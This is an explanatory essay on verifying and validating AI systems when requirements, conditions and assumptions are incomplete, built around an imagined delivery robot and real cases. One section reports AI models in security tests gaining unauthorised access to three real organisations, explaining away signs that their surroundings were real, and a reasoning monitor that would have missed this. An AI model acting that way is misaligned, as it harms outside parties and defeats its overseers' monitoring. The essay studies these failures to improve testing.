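# Verifying and validating AI systems when the problem is only partly known

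## What verification and validation check, and what can be missing

Engineers verify and validate a system before anyone relies on it. Verification is checking that the system meets its stated requirements, which are usually written in a specification of what it must and must not do. Validation is checking that the system serves its intended purpose in the conditions where people will use it. In *Verification and Validation in Artificial Intelligence*, Kanal (2019) expresses the two checks as the questions "Did I solve the problem correctly?" and "Did I solve the correct problem?"

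Verification and validation are older than modern AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes the definition of validation in its AI Risk Management Framework from ISO 9000, an international standard on quality management. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) gives the example of a software provider that verifies an AI system against a client's specifications, and a buyer that validates that the system meets its business needs. Validation is more demanding in one respect, because it requires knowing who will use the system and for what. The definitions are still not quite settled for AI. When NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026, it again asked the public how to define both terms.

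AI-written code can pass verification and fail validation. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI agent writes a change to the code, and an automated grader runs tests on it, so the tests act as the specification. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compares that grader with human judgement. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it into main means accepting it.) Four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, reviewed 296 changes by AI agents, most of which had passed the tests. They would have rejected roughly half of the passing changes. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the problem.

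Maintainers' judgments are imperfect too. When METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, they accepted only about 68%. METR's "half" already allows for this. The study is poor evidence of what agents can do now, because the agents had a single attempt with no feedback and the newest of them dates from late 2025. It is much better evidence that a test suite can leave out a good part of what a project needs. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes tests that are instead too strict, because a contributor wrote them to check one particular change, so a sound solution with a different design may fail them.

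### A delivery robot and four gaps

An imaginary delivery robot carries groceries along pavements and crosses roads on its own. At 1.4 metres per second, it takes five seconds to cross a road seven metres wide. Its specification has one rule for crossing, that the robot may leave the kerb only if no vehicle will reach the crossing within seven seconds, which allows two seconds to spare. Engineers can verify that the robot follows this rule by replaying recorded traffic and checking each time it leaves the kerb. A robot that never left the kerb would also pass this check, even though it would deliver no groceries.

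People's knowledge of such a robot can be incomplete in four areas: the requirement, the operating conditions, the case at hand and the evaluator's evidence.

The seven-second rule keeps the robot clear of cars, but a driver might still brake hard at the sight of it, or a cyclist might swerve. Someone has to decide whether such a crossing counts as safe before a tester can count the unsafe ones. Testing can't make that decision, so the requirement is incomplete until someone does.

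Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had this sort of problem with school buses. Its software made cars stop for a bus with flashing red lights, but it also had features to keep cars from impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. In some encounters, the software classed a stopped Waymo car as an obstruction and moved it on while the bus still had its stop arm out. Each behaviour is sensible alone, and the remedy was largely to rank stopping for the bus above getting out of its way. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The features had not caused the problem until a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. A gap in a requirement can therefore go unnoticed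 until another part of the system changes.

Operating conditions are the circumstances in which a system's makers intend it to work. Suppose the robot's makers listed darkness, rain and steep kerbs, but not flooded roads. In ten centimetres of water the robot slows to half a metre per second, so the crossing takes fourteen seconds and seven clear seconds are no longer enough.

On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. Because the car did detect the water, better sensors would not have fixed the problem. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars may drive that same day, using weather-related controls and changes to their maps. It called these restrictions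 "additional", so it had probably already considered floods but set the wrong limits.

A parked van causes a different problem by hiding part of the road. Even if the requirement is clear and parked vans are on the list, the robot can't tell whether a car is coming from the hidden part. The van limits the camera's view to 30 metres up the road, and a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in a little over two seconds.

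A similar case occurred in real life near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA's *Investigation* (2026) concerns a Waymo car that struck a child on 23 January 2026, after the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries, according to the company. David Shepardson reported Waymo's account that the car detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. NHTSA is examining whether the car was appropriately cautious so close to a school. This is again a question about the requirement, namely how slowly a car should pass something it cannot see behind. When facts are missing in a particular case, the underlying problem is often that nobody has decided how the system should act without them.

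The evaluator's evidence can be incomplete even when the robot is excellent. If the operator hands over logs only for the crossings that the robot finished alone, and withholds those in which a remote driver took control, the evaluator cannot tell whether the robot is good or only looks good because of the selection. Evidence can also be missing when the operator isn't hiding anything. NIST points out that a model's developer understands the model but seldom knows how resellers and customers will use it, while the end user knows the context but lacks the technical insight.

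For advanced AI models, the evidence is often partly public and partly private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses part of a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic. METR drew on a version of the report with five passages that the public version omits, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. It tries to mark the conclusions that rest on nonpublic evidence, so that outside readers can at least tell which parts they have to take on trust.

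### From a proof about a model to a claim about the street

Engineers often prove something about a system by proving it about a model, a simplified mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. A guarantee is a property shown to hold, given stated assumptions. An assumption is a condition that must hold in the world for a proof or a test result to apply to the real system. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of published assumptions, write the connection as a rule:

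(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is the model, and x is the material engineers had at design time, such as training data and calibration logs. w is the real system, and e is the environment it operates in. The letter u stands for all four together. The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". Ĝ is the guarantee about the model, G is the corresponding guarantee about the real system, and A is the assumptions that link the model to reality. The formula means that if the model has the property and the assumptions are true, then the real system has the property too.

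In the robot example, suppose the model contains approaching vehicles that never exceed 50 km/h, a sensor that reports every one of them within 100 metres, and a robot that waits whenever the sensor reports a vehicle and otherwise crosses in five seconds. At 50 km/h a vehicle travels about 97 metres in seven seconds, so the sensor reports any vehicle that could arrive within that time, and the robot waits. If the sensor reports nothing, the robot crosses and is off the road at least two seconds before a vehicle can arrive. The model therefore satisfies Ĝ, which is that no vehicle ever reaches the robot in the road. The engineers write down two assumptions, that real vehicles never exceed 50 km/h and that the real sensor reports every approaching vehicle within 100 metres.

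The parked van makes the sensor assumption false, so the rule supports no conclusion either way. The crossing may still go well, since there may be no car behind the van, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect that.

The flooded road is a worse case because a car can reach the robot even when both written assumptions are true and the proof is correct. The model treated the five-second crossing time as a constant, and nobody noticed that this was also an assumption about the road surface. The rule works only if A includes every condition that links the model to the world, and rechecking the proof will not reveal a condition that everyone took for granted. An evaluator with partial logs has a separate problem, because they may be unable to confirm A even if it is complete and true. If the makers chose the wrong requirement, the rule can work correctly and give a sound guarantee of the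 wrong property.

Li and colleagues also require that an assumption could turn out either true or false. They exclude statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably", which no observation could contradict. One assumption they accept is that there is no distribution shift, meaning that what the system observes in operation follows the same statistical pattern as the data its makers used to train and calibrate the model. If the robot's makers collected all their pictures in summer, a snowy week would test that assumption.

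In physical machines, such links break for ordinary reasons. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on a spacecraft arm that grasps debris. Its engineers formalised 20 requirements, including avoiding collisions and touching the target in the correct place, and tested the system in simulation and on a physical testbed. Hardware limits interfered with some requirements that had looked satisfied in simulation.

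### What more trials can settle

Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trial crossings on dry roads and a vehicle comes too close on three of them. The failure rate on dry roads is probably near 0.3%, though another 1,000 crossings might produce one failure or six. This variation is due to chance and can be measured by running more trials. The typical error of the estimate falls from about 0.17 percentage points after 1,000 crossings to about 0.017 after 100,000.

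Now suppose that in real use one crossing in a hundred is on a flooded road, and that the robot fails on half of those. Its overall failure rate is then about 0.8% (0.99 × 0.3% + 0.01 × 50%). However many dry trials the makers run, their estimate will approach 0.3%. They need to know that the trials should include floods, and that knowledge has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from rainfall records or someone who knows the town. Once floods are included, uncertainty about the failure rate on flooded roads comes from chance variation, as it does for dry roads, and more trials can reduce it.

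Both kinds of uncertainty appear in METR's study of code changes. METR estimated that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5 points. The standard error covers chance variation in the pass rates but not the choice of which AI models to study. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. More code changes from the same models would have reduced the standard error without showing which models belonged in the sample. METR therefore treats the trend as weak evidence.

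### Why learned systems widen the gaps

A bridge or a lift can also meet conditions that nobody listed. The problem is worse for learned systems, mainly because people tend to use them for tasks whose rules experts can't state. When experts can state the rules, engineers can often program them directly. DAISY, a prototype for emergency-department triage that Farrell and colleagues describe, applies rules that clinicians specified, and its designers made sure that people could examine its decisions. Nobody can write such rules for recognising a van, because a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels is 1.8 million numbers and there is no accepted definition of "van" in terms of them. Engineers instead train a neural network on labelled pictures. The labels are then often the only specification, and they cover only those pictures.

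People state requirements and operating conditions in symbolic terms such as "pedestrian" or "wet road", while the learned components work statistically. *Toward a Methodology for the Verification and Validation of AI-Based Systems* calls the resulting mismatch a semantic gap. With a general-purpose language model, even the purpose is hard to define. Its developer cannot list the tasks users will bring, and whether a reworded email is good depends on who will read it.

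Without defining a vehicle in pixels, the robot's makers can still require that no vehicle hit the robot. They can state the requirement for the whole machine and work backwards to what the detector has to deliver. This makes the requirement easier to state, but it assumes that the detector reports every approaching vehicle within 100 metres. Much of the difficulty is then in showing that a neural network does this, and NIST considers formal verification of large models generally out of reach. Li and colleagues also found that published guarantees rarely include their assumptions about neural components.

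## Writing down requirements, operating conditions and assumptions

Before testing anything, an evaluator has to write down what the system is for, what it must do, where it may operate and what its makers assume. The delivery robot's purpose might be to bring groceries to customers' doors without endangering or obstructing anyone on the way. Nobody can test that until someone defines what counts as endangering a person. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) give the example of "maintain a safe distance", which has no precise meaning until someone adds the context and the assumptions about the surroundings.

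A requirement is checkable if a log or a trial could show that the robot broke it. The seven-second rule is checkable. The makers might add that no approaching vehicle should brake harder than 3 metres per second squared while the robot is in the road, which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop. They might also require the robot to deliver 95% of orders within an hour, which rules out a robot that never leaves the kerb. Someone has to choose these numbers and decide which requirement takes priority when two conflict, as Waymo found with school buses.

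For operating conditions, the makers had listed darkness, rain and steep kerbs. A fuller version would also limit the robot to roads at most seven metres wide, with a speed limit of 50 km/h or less, no standing water and a clear view of 100 metres each way. If a parked van blocks that view, the robot has to walk on and cross somewhere else. These limits help only if the robot can detect when it has reached them. It can measure its view, but a camera may not distinguish a wet road from a flooded one, so the makers need another way to detect water or a rule that keeps the robot indoors after heavy rain.

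The developers then list their assumptions, though the list will never be complete. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that developers cannot foresee every situation an automated vehicle will meet, whether or not it uses AI. They want developers to document their assumptions about the vehicle's surroundings, then check and update them for as long as the vehicle is in use. This is easier if every assumption has a test before use, a monitor during use, or at least a named owner who must find out whether it is true.

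| Assumption | Test before use | Monitor in use | Owner | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vehicle exceeds 50 km/h | Speed survey of each road | Log of vehicle speeds | Route planner | False on two of twelve roads, since removed |
| The sensor reports every vehicle within 100 metres | Trials with cars at known distances | Comparison with a second sensor | Sensor engineer | True by day, untested at night |
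| The robot crosses in five seconds | Timed crossings | Wheel speed | Drive engineer | False in standing water |
| Drivers do not brake hard or swerve at the sight of the robot | None yet | None yet | Safety manager | Unknown |

Because the row about drivers is marked "unknown", the makers can't claim that the robot meets its braking requirement until the safety manager has found out how drivers react, perhaps by filming a few hundred crossings. If they had left the row out, a reader couldn't tell whether they had thought about drivers at all.

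### What published assumptions leave out

Specialists often leave out parts of such a list. Li and colleagues read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems (software-controlled machines such as cars and drones) and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They copied out each guarantee, the assumptions behind it and any stated consequences of an assumption failing, looking for phrases such as "provided that" as well as the word "assume". They then gave each assumption one or more of 14 labels, such as "sensing" or "timing", and tried to restate it in symbols. They grouped the labels into four broad categories. Many assumptions had several labels, so the percentages below are shares of the 637 labels.

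More than half of the labels (53.8%) concerned the mathematical model, for example simplifications of the system. Sensing and perception together made up only 8.5%. Perception is the interpretation of sensor data, as when a neural network classifies a patch of pixels as a car. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, yet perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance guarantees. Li and colleagues suspect that many papers assume accurate sensing without saying so. They contrast this with a paper by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay, whose guarantee holds if no more than a fixed number of measurements are missing in any run of a given length, a condition an engineer can check against a sensor's log.

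Most papers treated a neural network as a general kind of function, such as a smooth one, without stating what they assumed about the network itself. If a guarantee based on such a general assumption fails, it is hard to tell whether the network was responsible. The few more specific papers usually described how the network was trained, or limited how fast its output could change as its input changed. Many safety guarantees also applied only from certain starting states, and a reader could easily mistake them for general ones.

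The survey covers published papers, so it doesn't show what engineers record in their own files, and page limits may explain some of the omissions. Labelling the assumptions also took judgement. Li and colleagues warn that they may have used their broadest label, for simplifications of the system, on assumptions that belonged under sensing, perception or neural networks. The shortage of sensing assumptions is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

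The robot's proof has a gap of this kind. It assumes that the sensor reports every vehicle within 100 metres, but sets no limit on how long this takes. A car at 50 km/h covers the distance from 100 metres to the critical 97 metres in 0.2 seconds. If the sensor takes longer than that, the robot may leave the kerb with less than seven clear seconds.

Li and colleagues recommend that authors state limits on noise, delay and missed detections, and then show how the result changes as those limits change. The robot's makers can do the same for the speed of approaching cars. At 60 km/h, slightly over the speed limit, a car just outside the sensor's range arrives in six seconds, which leaves the robot one second to spare instead of two. At 72 km/h the car arrives just as the robot reaches the far kerb, and at 80 km/h it could hit the robot.

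Where chance is involved, they suggest a standard form for the guarantee:

Pr_D [ Pr_Ω [guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over what happens in use (Ω), and the outer one is over the data the makers happened to collect (D). If α is 0.001 and δ is 0.05, the makers claim at least a 95% chance that they collected data for which the guarantee holds on at least 99.9% of crossings. Stating α and δ separately keeps readers from mistaking confidence in the data for safety on the road.

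### A false assumption in Anthropic's security tests

Even a clear, written assumption can be false. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers exercises in which AI models had to find information hidden on a fictional network. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. Models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, so at least one test had relied on the false assumption about six months before either company noticed.

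The assumption of "no internet access" had none of the protections in the robot's table. Nobody had checked every network path before the tests began or was watching the logs in real time, and the misunderstanding suggests that nobody was clearly responsible for the assumption. It mattered because Anthropic had removed the safeguards it normally ships with its models in order to measure what they could do, which, as Anthropic acknowledges, is safe only if the test is properly contained.

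In July Anthropic mostly blamed the set-up, because its own prompts had given the models false information. By September it had revised this view and concluded that the models had also tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet, and had pursued their task recklessly. For the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, its researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased research model had stopped during its own incident when it recognised that its target was real, but it continued in most of the reruns.

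Correct network settings would have prevented the incidents but left a second assumption untested, that a model would stop if its surroundings turned out to be real. Anthropic had never run an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no solution within the permitted systems. The findings are Anthropic's own, though it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

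Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to verify the network configuration before every evaluation and to monitor each run in real time. It also asks them to state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If someone misconfigures the network, the claim becomes false but the instruction still applies. Monitors can depend on the same false assumption as the system they watch. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's statements that the environment was simulated. A log of network traffic would be better evidence, since it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

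### Optimising for an incomplete requirement

An omission from a specification does more harm when developers train a system to score as highly as possible on the requirements that are included. Suppose they train the robot to maximise deliveries per hour, subject to the seven-second rule, but forget the requirement about braking. The robot then scores best by stepping out as soon as a gap in traffic reaches seven seconds, even if that alarms drivers.

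*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem mathematically. A person cares about L attributes of the world but gives the system an objective that includes only J of them, where J < L. The attributes' values make up the state of the world, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and the person's utility U(s) rises with each value. Resources are limited by a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each value. Once resources are fully in use, the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. It keeps increasing the value of its objective until it reaches the highest value available or comes as close to it as possible.

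Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is harder still. With invented starting values, and no attribute allowed below zero, optimisation could go like this:

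| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, but utility rises to its highest possible value of 20 and then falls below where it began. Anyone who evaluated the service early would have good reason to think the objective was sensible.

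Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such a decline is inevitable under two conditions. The first is that, for any level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that some attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough. Utility then eventually drops below any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes and however the system optimises. The result assumes that the objective never changes and that the system never stops, so it doesn't show that every incomplete objective does harm in practice.

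The model allows two remedies. The system could keep every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. This is hard to arrange because the system would have to leave alone many things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, a person could inspect the world at regular intervals and either change the objective or switch the system off. In the worst case inspections achieve nothing, and the only safe choice would be to switch the system off at once, because it might sacrifice a great deal of something unmentioned for a tiny gain in the objective before the first inspection.

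Regular inspection does work if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time between inspections. The person must also choose the right attributes for the objective, namely those with the highest sensitivity, which is the gain in utility per unit of resource:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In the example, each attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for diversity, so the designers were right to begin with revenue and engagement. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop. Combining the two remedies guarantees that the system reaches the best possible state, but the designers must then meet the requirements of both.

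Designers might try to avoid inspections by writing a fuller objective at the start. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates the minimum information a fixed objective would need for a very capable system to pursue it safely. This minimum grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. It also grows as particular outcomes become harder to bring about, because the objective then has to specify more alternatives in case the preferred ones are impossible.

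Marklund and colleagues argue that the amount of information required is impractically large in complex settings, but this depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose the best possible score is 1, the safety threshold is 0.5 and a system pursuing an arbitrary goal would score about 0.01. Suppose too that even the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being within reach. The formula then gives about 2.3 million bits, or 300 kilobytes, which is easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues have in mind terabytes to describe a single outcome and millions or billions of alternatives. Their main theorem also assumes that the system can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another, and they relax this only partly. They show that limiting a system's capabilities can make an imperfect objective useful, but leave open when updating the objective would prevent catastrophe.

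### Revising a specification

Marklund and colleagues note that designers can usually correct an objective for any one failure once they have identified it. Specifications can be corrected in the same way if someone is willing to change them. Zheng and colleagues propose a "living assurance specification", a machine-readable collection of requirements, assumptions and safety properties that engineers would use throughout a system's life. Each requirement would link to the regulation or document it came from, the tests that exercise it, the proofs that formalise it and the monitors that enforce it. When testing or use revealed a new condition, engineers would revise the specification and follow the links to see what else had to change.

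This is a long-term research goal, and some properties can't be monitored because they depend on future behaviour or on facts that no sensor can observe. Zheng and colleagues expect general-purpose AI models to help draft requirements from regulations and accident reports. A well-formed draft can still omit an important exception, so they want independent checks and human review before anyone relies on one.

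Revision also weakens earlier evidence. If the robot's makers lengthen the seven-second rule to nine seconds, they can replay their recorded traffic against the new rule in an afternoon. But they ran their 1,000 trial crossings under the old rule. A robot that waits longer will cross in different gaps and may block the pavement more often, so the failure rate from those trials may not apply to it.

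The problem is worse when the makers revise the specification because the robot failed. If they exclude flooded roads after several failures there, the recorded failure rate falls even though the robot hasn't changed. Restricting the operating conditions this way is reasonable if the robot actually stays off flooded roads, but otherwise it is misleading.

Zheng and colleagues accept that changes to a system or its surroundings can invalidate earlier claims. They therefore connect each claim to its evidence and to the assumptions behind that evidence, so that engineers can see what they need to repeat. A new camera that meets the same written contract, which states what it needs and what it delivers, might require only local checks, but a change in how the robot represents the road could undermine several claims at once. The rules for telling such cases apart still have to be worked out.

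The objection is strongest against unrecorded revisions. Refusing to revise is no better, because evidence that a robot meets a specification known to be faulty is of little use. The makers can keep every dated version of the specification and record which version each result belongs to. The flooded crossings then remain on file as failures under the first version, and new trials under the second have to show that the robot stays at the kerb.

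## Proving properties from a partial model of the environment

Once engineers have written down the requirements and assumptions, they can try to prove that the robot meets some of the requirements. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check a model of a system against a precisely stated property, such as "no vehicle ever reaches the robot while it is in the road". A program called a model checker searches the model for any way to break the property. If there is none, the engineers have a proof that covers every behaviour of the model, including those that no tester would think to try. Otherwise, the program usually produces a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that breaks the property.

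A simple model of the robot could record, second by second, how soon the nearest vehicle will arrive and how far across the road the robot is. With the seven-second rule and a five-second crossing, the model checker goes through every arrival time and finds no collision. If the engineers change one line so that a crossing may take anything from five to fourteen seconds, the model checker finds a counterexample in which the robot sets off when a vehicle is eight seconds away and is still in the road when the vehicle arrives. The engineers can discover this without thinking of floods, as long as they doubt that every crossing takes five seconds.

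### Putting ignorance into the model

The model treats the variable crossing time as an unrestricted choice. It lists what could happen without assigning probabilities, and a proof has to hold for every possibility. This works well when the possibilities have firm limits, as a pedestrian's running speed does. If the limits are too loose, such as when drivers in the model may accelerate to any speed at any moment, a collision is always possible and safety cannot be proved.

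Engineers who know something about the probabilities can use ranges instead. Suppose each crossing fails with a probability p somewhere between 0.001 and 0.01, and a delivery has ten independent crossings. The probability that at least one of them fails is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

The probability that a delivery fails is between about 1.0% and 9.6%. If the makers have promised that no more than 5% of deliveries will fail, the model neither proves nor refutes the promise. To prove it, they would have to reduce the upper bound on the failure probability of each crossing to about 0.51%, for example by running several hundred more trial crossings without a failure.

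| Failure rate per crossing | Failure rate per delivery | Is the 5% limit met? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 1.0% to 9.6% | Undecided |
| 0.1% to 0.5% | 1.0% to 4.9% | Proved |
| 0.6% to 1% | 5.8% to 9.6% | Refuted |

Heavy rain could affect all ten crossings at once, in which case their failures would not be independent. This hardly changes the worst case, because the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the ten separate chances, which is 10%. It changes the best case more, because only 0.1% of deliveries might fail if the failures always happened together.

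When engineers have no equations for a system, they can learn a model from its recorded behaviour and calculate a limit on the model's error. Such limits usually hold with a stated confidence, and reaching a high confidence can take a lot of data. *Data-Driven Probabilistic Evaluation of Logic Properties with PAC-Confidence on Mealy Machines* (Plambeck, Salamati and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coffee machine with four inputs. Over five steps there are 4⁵ = 1,024 input sequences, of which the paper's method counted 272 as safe. After 1,000 samples, the paper's formula gives only 45% confidence in that result. Reaching 95% would take about 11,000 samples, even though the machine is deterministic and trying each sequence once would give the exact answer. The formula has to hold for every machine of this type, so it requires far more samples than a small machine needs.

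### A vision system with uncertain errors

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, use ranges for a machine that steers by camera. They assume that engineers know how the machine moves and how its controller responds, but not what mistakes its vision system will make. The method also needs a precise property to prove and records that pair the machine's true state with the vision system's estimate of it.

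Peper and colleagues divide the possible states into tiles. For each tile, they count how often the vision system produced each estimate, and convert the counts into ranges with the Clopper–Pearson formula, a cautious standard method. (For the robot's three failures in 1,000 dry crossings, this formula gives a 95% range of about 0.06% to 0.87%.) From the equations of motion, they work out which tiles the machine could enter next. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model that contains both probability ranges and unrestricted choices. A model checker then calculates the lowest possible probability of success, 1 − β, by taking the most harmful value in every range and the most harmful choice at every step. The guarantee is

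Pr_D [ Pr [the machine satisfies the property] ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α

This is the nested form that Li and colleagues recommend. α is the accepted risk that, by chance, the data (D) were unrepresentative enough to leave some true probability outside its range. The published algorithm sets this risk separately for each tile, so with hundreds of tiles, the chance that at least one range is wrong could be much higher than α.

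So far the guarantee applies only to the environment where the engineers collected their data. For a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect more records and use Bayesian statistics to work out which error probabilities are plausible there. Their confidence that the old model still fits, 1 − γ, is the share of these plausible values that lie inside the old ranges. They calculate this confidence for each tile and take the median as the score for the whole system.

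In the main experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. The model had 576 tiles, with 200 estimates for each. Across ten starting points, the guaranteed minimum chance of success ranged from 69% to 84%. In a separate set of trials, the agent succeeded every time although the guarantee was only 58%, so the guarantee was correct but a poor measure of how well the agent performed.

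Peper and colleagues then added a bias to the noise, which cut the success rate to between 2.5% and 50.5%. The validation score was zero in all ten of these environments and between 0.65 and 0.78 in four unchanged ones. The score separated these two groups perfectly, but the researchers had excluded smaller biases, where an evaluator would most need help, because they could not tell whether those environments still fitted the model.

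The median score is another weakness. Peper and colleagues chose it because tiles with little data gave misleadingly low scores, but their theorem about new environments is meant for a stricter score based on the worst tile. A median can stay high when almost half the tiles have changed, and for the delivery robot, the few tiles in which a car is about 100 metres away matter more than most. The model also draws new noise at every step, whereas low sun could dazzle a real camera for an entire crossing.

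In a second experiment, a neural network estimated a simulated car's position from noisy images, and the car had to reach the top of a hill. The guaranteed chance of success was 99.9%, but the starting points were favourable. In one, the car began at top speed with 0.25 units left to travel on a track 1.8 units long. Peper and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs large models and has difficulty with non-linear motion.

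### A system with unknown dynamics

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) assume less knowledge in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*. They have no equations for how the system moves, only recorded pairs of a state and the state that followed. They also specify a goal, some unsafe regions and the set of states to consider.

The number of tiles in a model grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten divisions per variable, two variables need 100 tiles and 26 variables need 10²⁶. Reed and colleagues therefore train a neural network, called an encoder, to compress each state into two numbers, and do the proof in this smaller "latent space".

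Compression loses information, and a proof has to account for the loss. In one example, a state has two variables, x and y, and the encoder keeps only their sum, z = x + y. The next sum is 1.1x. The states (1, 2) and (2, 1) both have a sum of 3, but the next sum is 1.1 for the first and 2.2 for the second. The next sum can't be predicted from z alone, so the model has to allow a set of possible values.

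To learn these sets, Reed and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. An extra variable stands for the information that the encoder discarded. If the system has no noise, the error of a prediction has a limit:

|μ(x) − Ψ(x)| ≤ σ(x) √(B² − d)

Here μ(x) is the prediction, Ψ(x) is the true value and σ(x) is the uncertainty, which is larger where data are sparse. B limits how irregular the true function can be. The correction d comes from the data, and engineers can set it to zero to be cautious.

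Reed and colleagues divide the latent space into cells and record a possible move from one cell to another whenever the prediction, allowing for its error, could fall in the second cell. They enlarge the unsafe regions and shrink the goal, so that inaccuracies in the mapping make the proof harder to obtain but don't make it false. A model checker then identifies the cells from which the system is certain to reach the goal safely. The same guarantee holds for every original state that the encoder maps to one of these cells, with at least 99.99% confidence in their experiments.

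| System | Variables before compression | Share of latent space proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| Decaying rotation | 3 | More than 99.9% |
| The same system with redundant variables | 6 | 100% |
| The same six variables with an obstacle | 6 | 47% |
| Robot that steers by distance readings | 26 | 48% |

The last column is a share of the compressed space, not a probability of success. The 26-variable robot, at 48%, may also succeed from many of the starting points that remain unproved. In the test with an obstacle, only about 40% of the simulated runs from cells counted as certain to fail hit the obstacle, and the rest reached the goal. Compression was still worthwhile. When Reed and colleagues tried the six-variable proof without it, after 51 minutes they had proved success only for states already inside the goal.

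The 99.99% covers only the random sampling used to map regions into the latent space, not the assumptions that the system has no noise, that each record contains everything relevant to the next state, and that the value of B is correct. Calculating B requires knowing or estimating how quickly the system's next state can change as the current state does.

The method also assumes smoothness, but the 26-variable robot's distance readings jump when a beam moves past the edge of an obstacle. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that their type of Gaussian process technically cannot represent such jumps, but they argue that the extra variable fills each jump with a continuous set of possibilities, which makes the proof more cautious. More generally, they assume that the true function is extremely close to one that their method can represent, which they call a standard assumption. No finite set of records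 can confirm this, so an evaluator should list the assumption beside the 99.99% figure and look for independent reasons to believe it.

### Wide models and narrow models

A model that allows more possibilities is more likely to include what really happens, but it makes proofs harder, and engineers may be able to prove very little about it. Peper and colleagues found this tradeoff when they varied α. Demanding more confidence in the data widened the ranges, which made new data more likely to fit the model but lowered the chance of success that they could prove. Tile size had a similar effect. Reducing the tile width from one unit to half a unit raised the guaranteed chance of success from 3.6% to 99.98% but lowered the validation score from 0.46 to 0.41.

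The delivery robot's makers could assume that no vehicle exceeds 200 km/h, rather than 50 km/h. This is almost certainly true, but a car at that speed would cover the sensor's 100-metre range in under two seconds, so the proof would fail. A good compromise is the widest assumption that still allows a proof. Only a car faster than 72 km/h could reach the robot, so the makers can assume a limit of 70 km/h. That assumption is much more likely to be true than a 50 km/h limit, but it uses up nearly all of the two spare seconds.

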